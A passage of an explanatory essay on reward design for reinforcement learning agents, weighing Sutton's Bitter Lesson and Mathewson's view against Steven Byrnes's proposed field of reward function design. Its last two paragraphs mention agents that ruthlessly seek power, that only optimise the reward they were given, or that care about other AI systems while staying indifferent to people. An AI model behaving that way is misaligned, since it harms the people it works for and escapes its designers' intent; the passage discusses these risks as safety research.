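A broader objection comes from Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that building human ideas about thinking into AI eventually loses to general methods that use more computation. Mathewson applies this to rewards and concludes that researchers should stop designing and implementing them by hand. The Go program AlphaGo supports this view, since its reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. So does OpenAI's Dota bot, which learned creep blocking without the special reward once used to teach it.

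The objection is strong against hints, because a hint saves training and so loses value as computation gets cheaper, while any error in it can remain. But an agent can't learn from more computation which requirements its designers left out. It only gets better at earning the reward it has. Even AlphaGo's reward needed some human design. Go players usually agree on when a game is over, but a program needs an exact rule for ending and scoring it. Mathewson also expects rewards to keep coming from people, and wants better ways to turn their judgements into training signals.

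Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws the opposite practical conclusion in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He expects researchers to return to reinforcement learning agents as a path to human-level AI, and wants them to study which rewards would produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power. His main reason to think such rewards exist is that humans have social instincts. A reply to a comment on the post includes curiosity, reward shaping and methods that infer rewards from behaviour in the proposed field.

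This proposal is partly compatible with automatic search. Byrnes accepts that experiments may have to set the strength of each drive, because people also do badly when their drives are far too strong or too weak. But a search can choose only among the rewards it can represent. If all of them lead to dangerous behaviour, a better search won't help, so Byrnes thinks researchers first need theory to find a set of rewards that contains some good ones. Tests also have to resemble the real world closely enough for researchers to tell good rewards from bad. For example, an agent could learn to care about the other AI systems in its training environment and still be indifferent to people.
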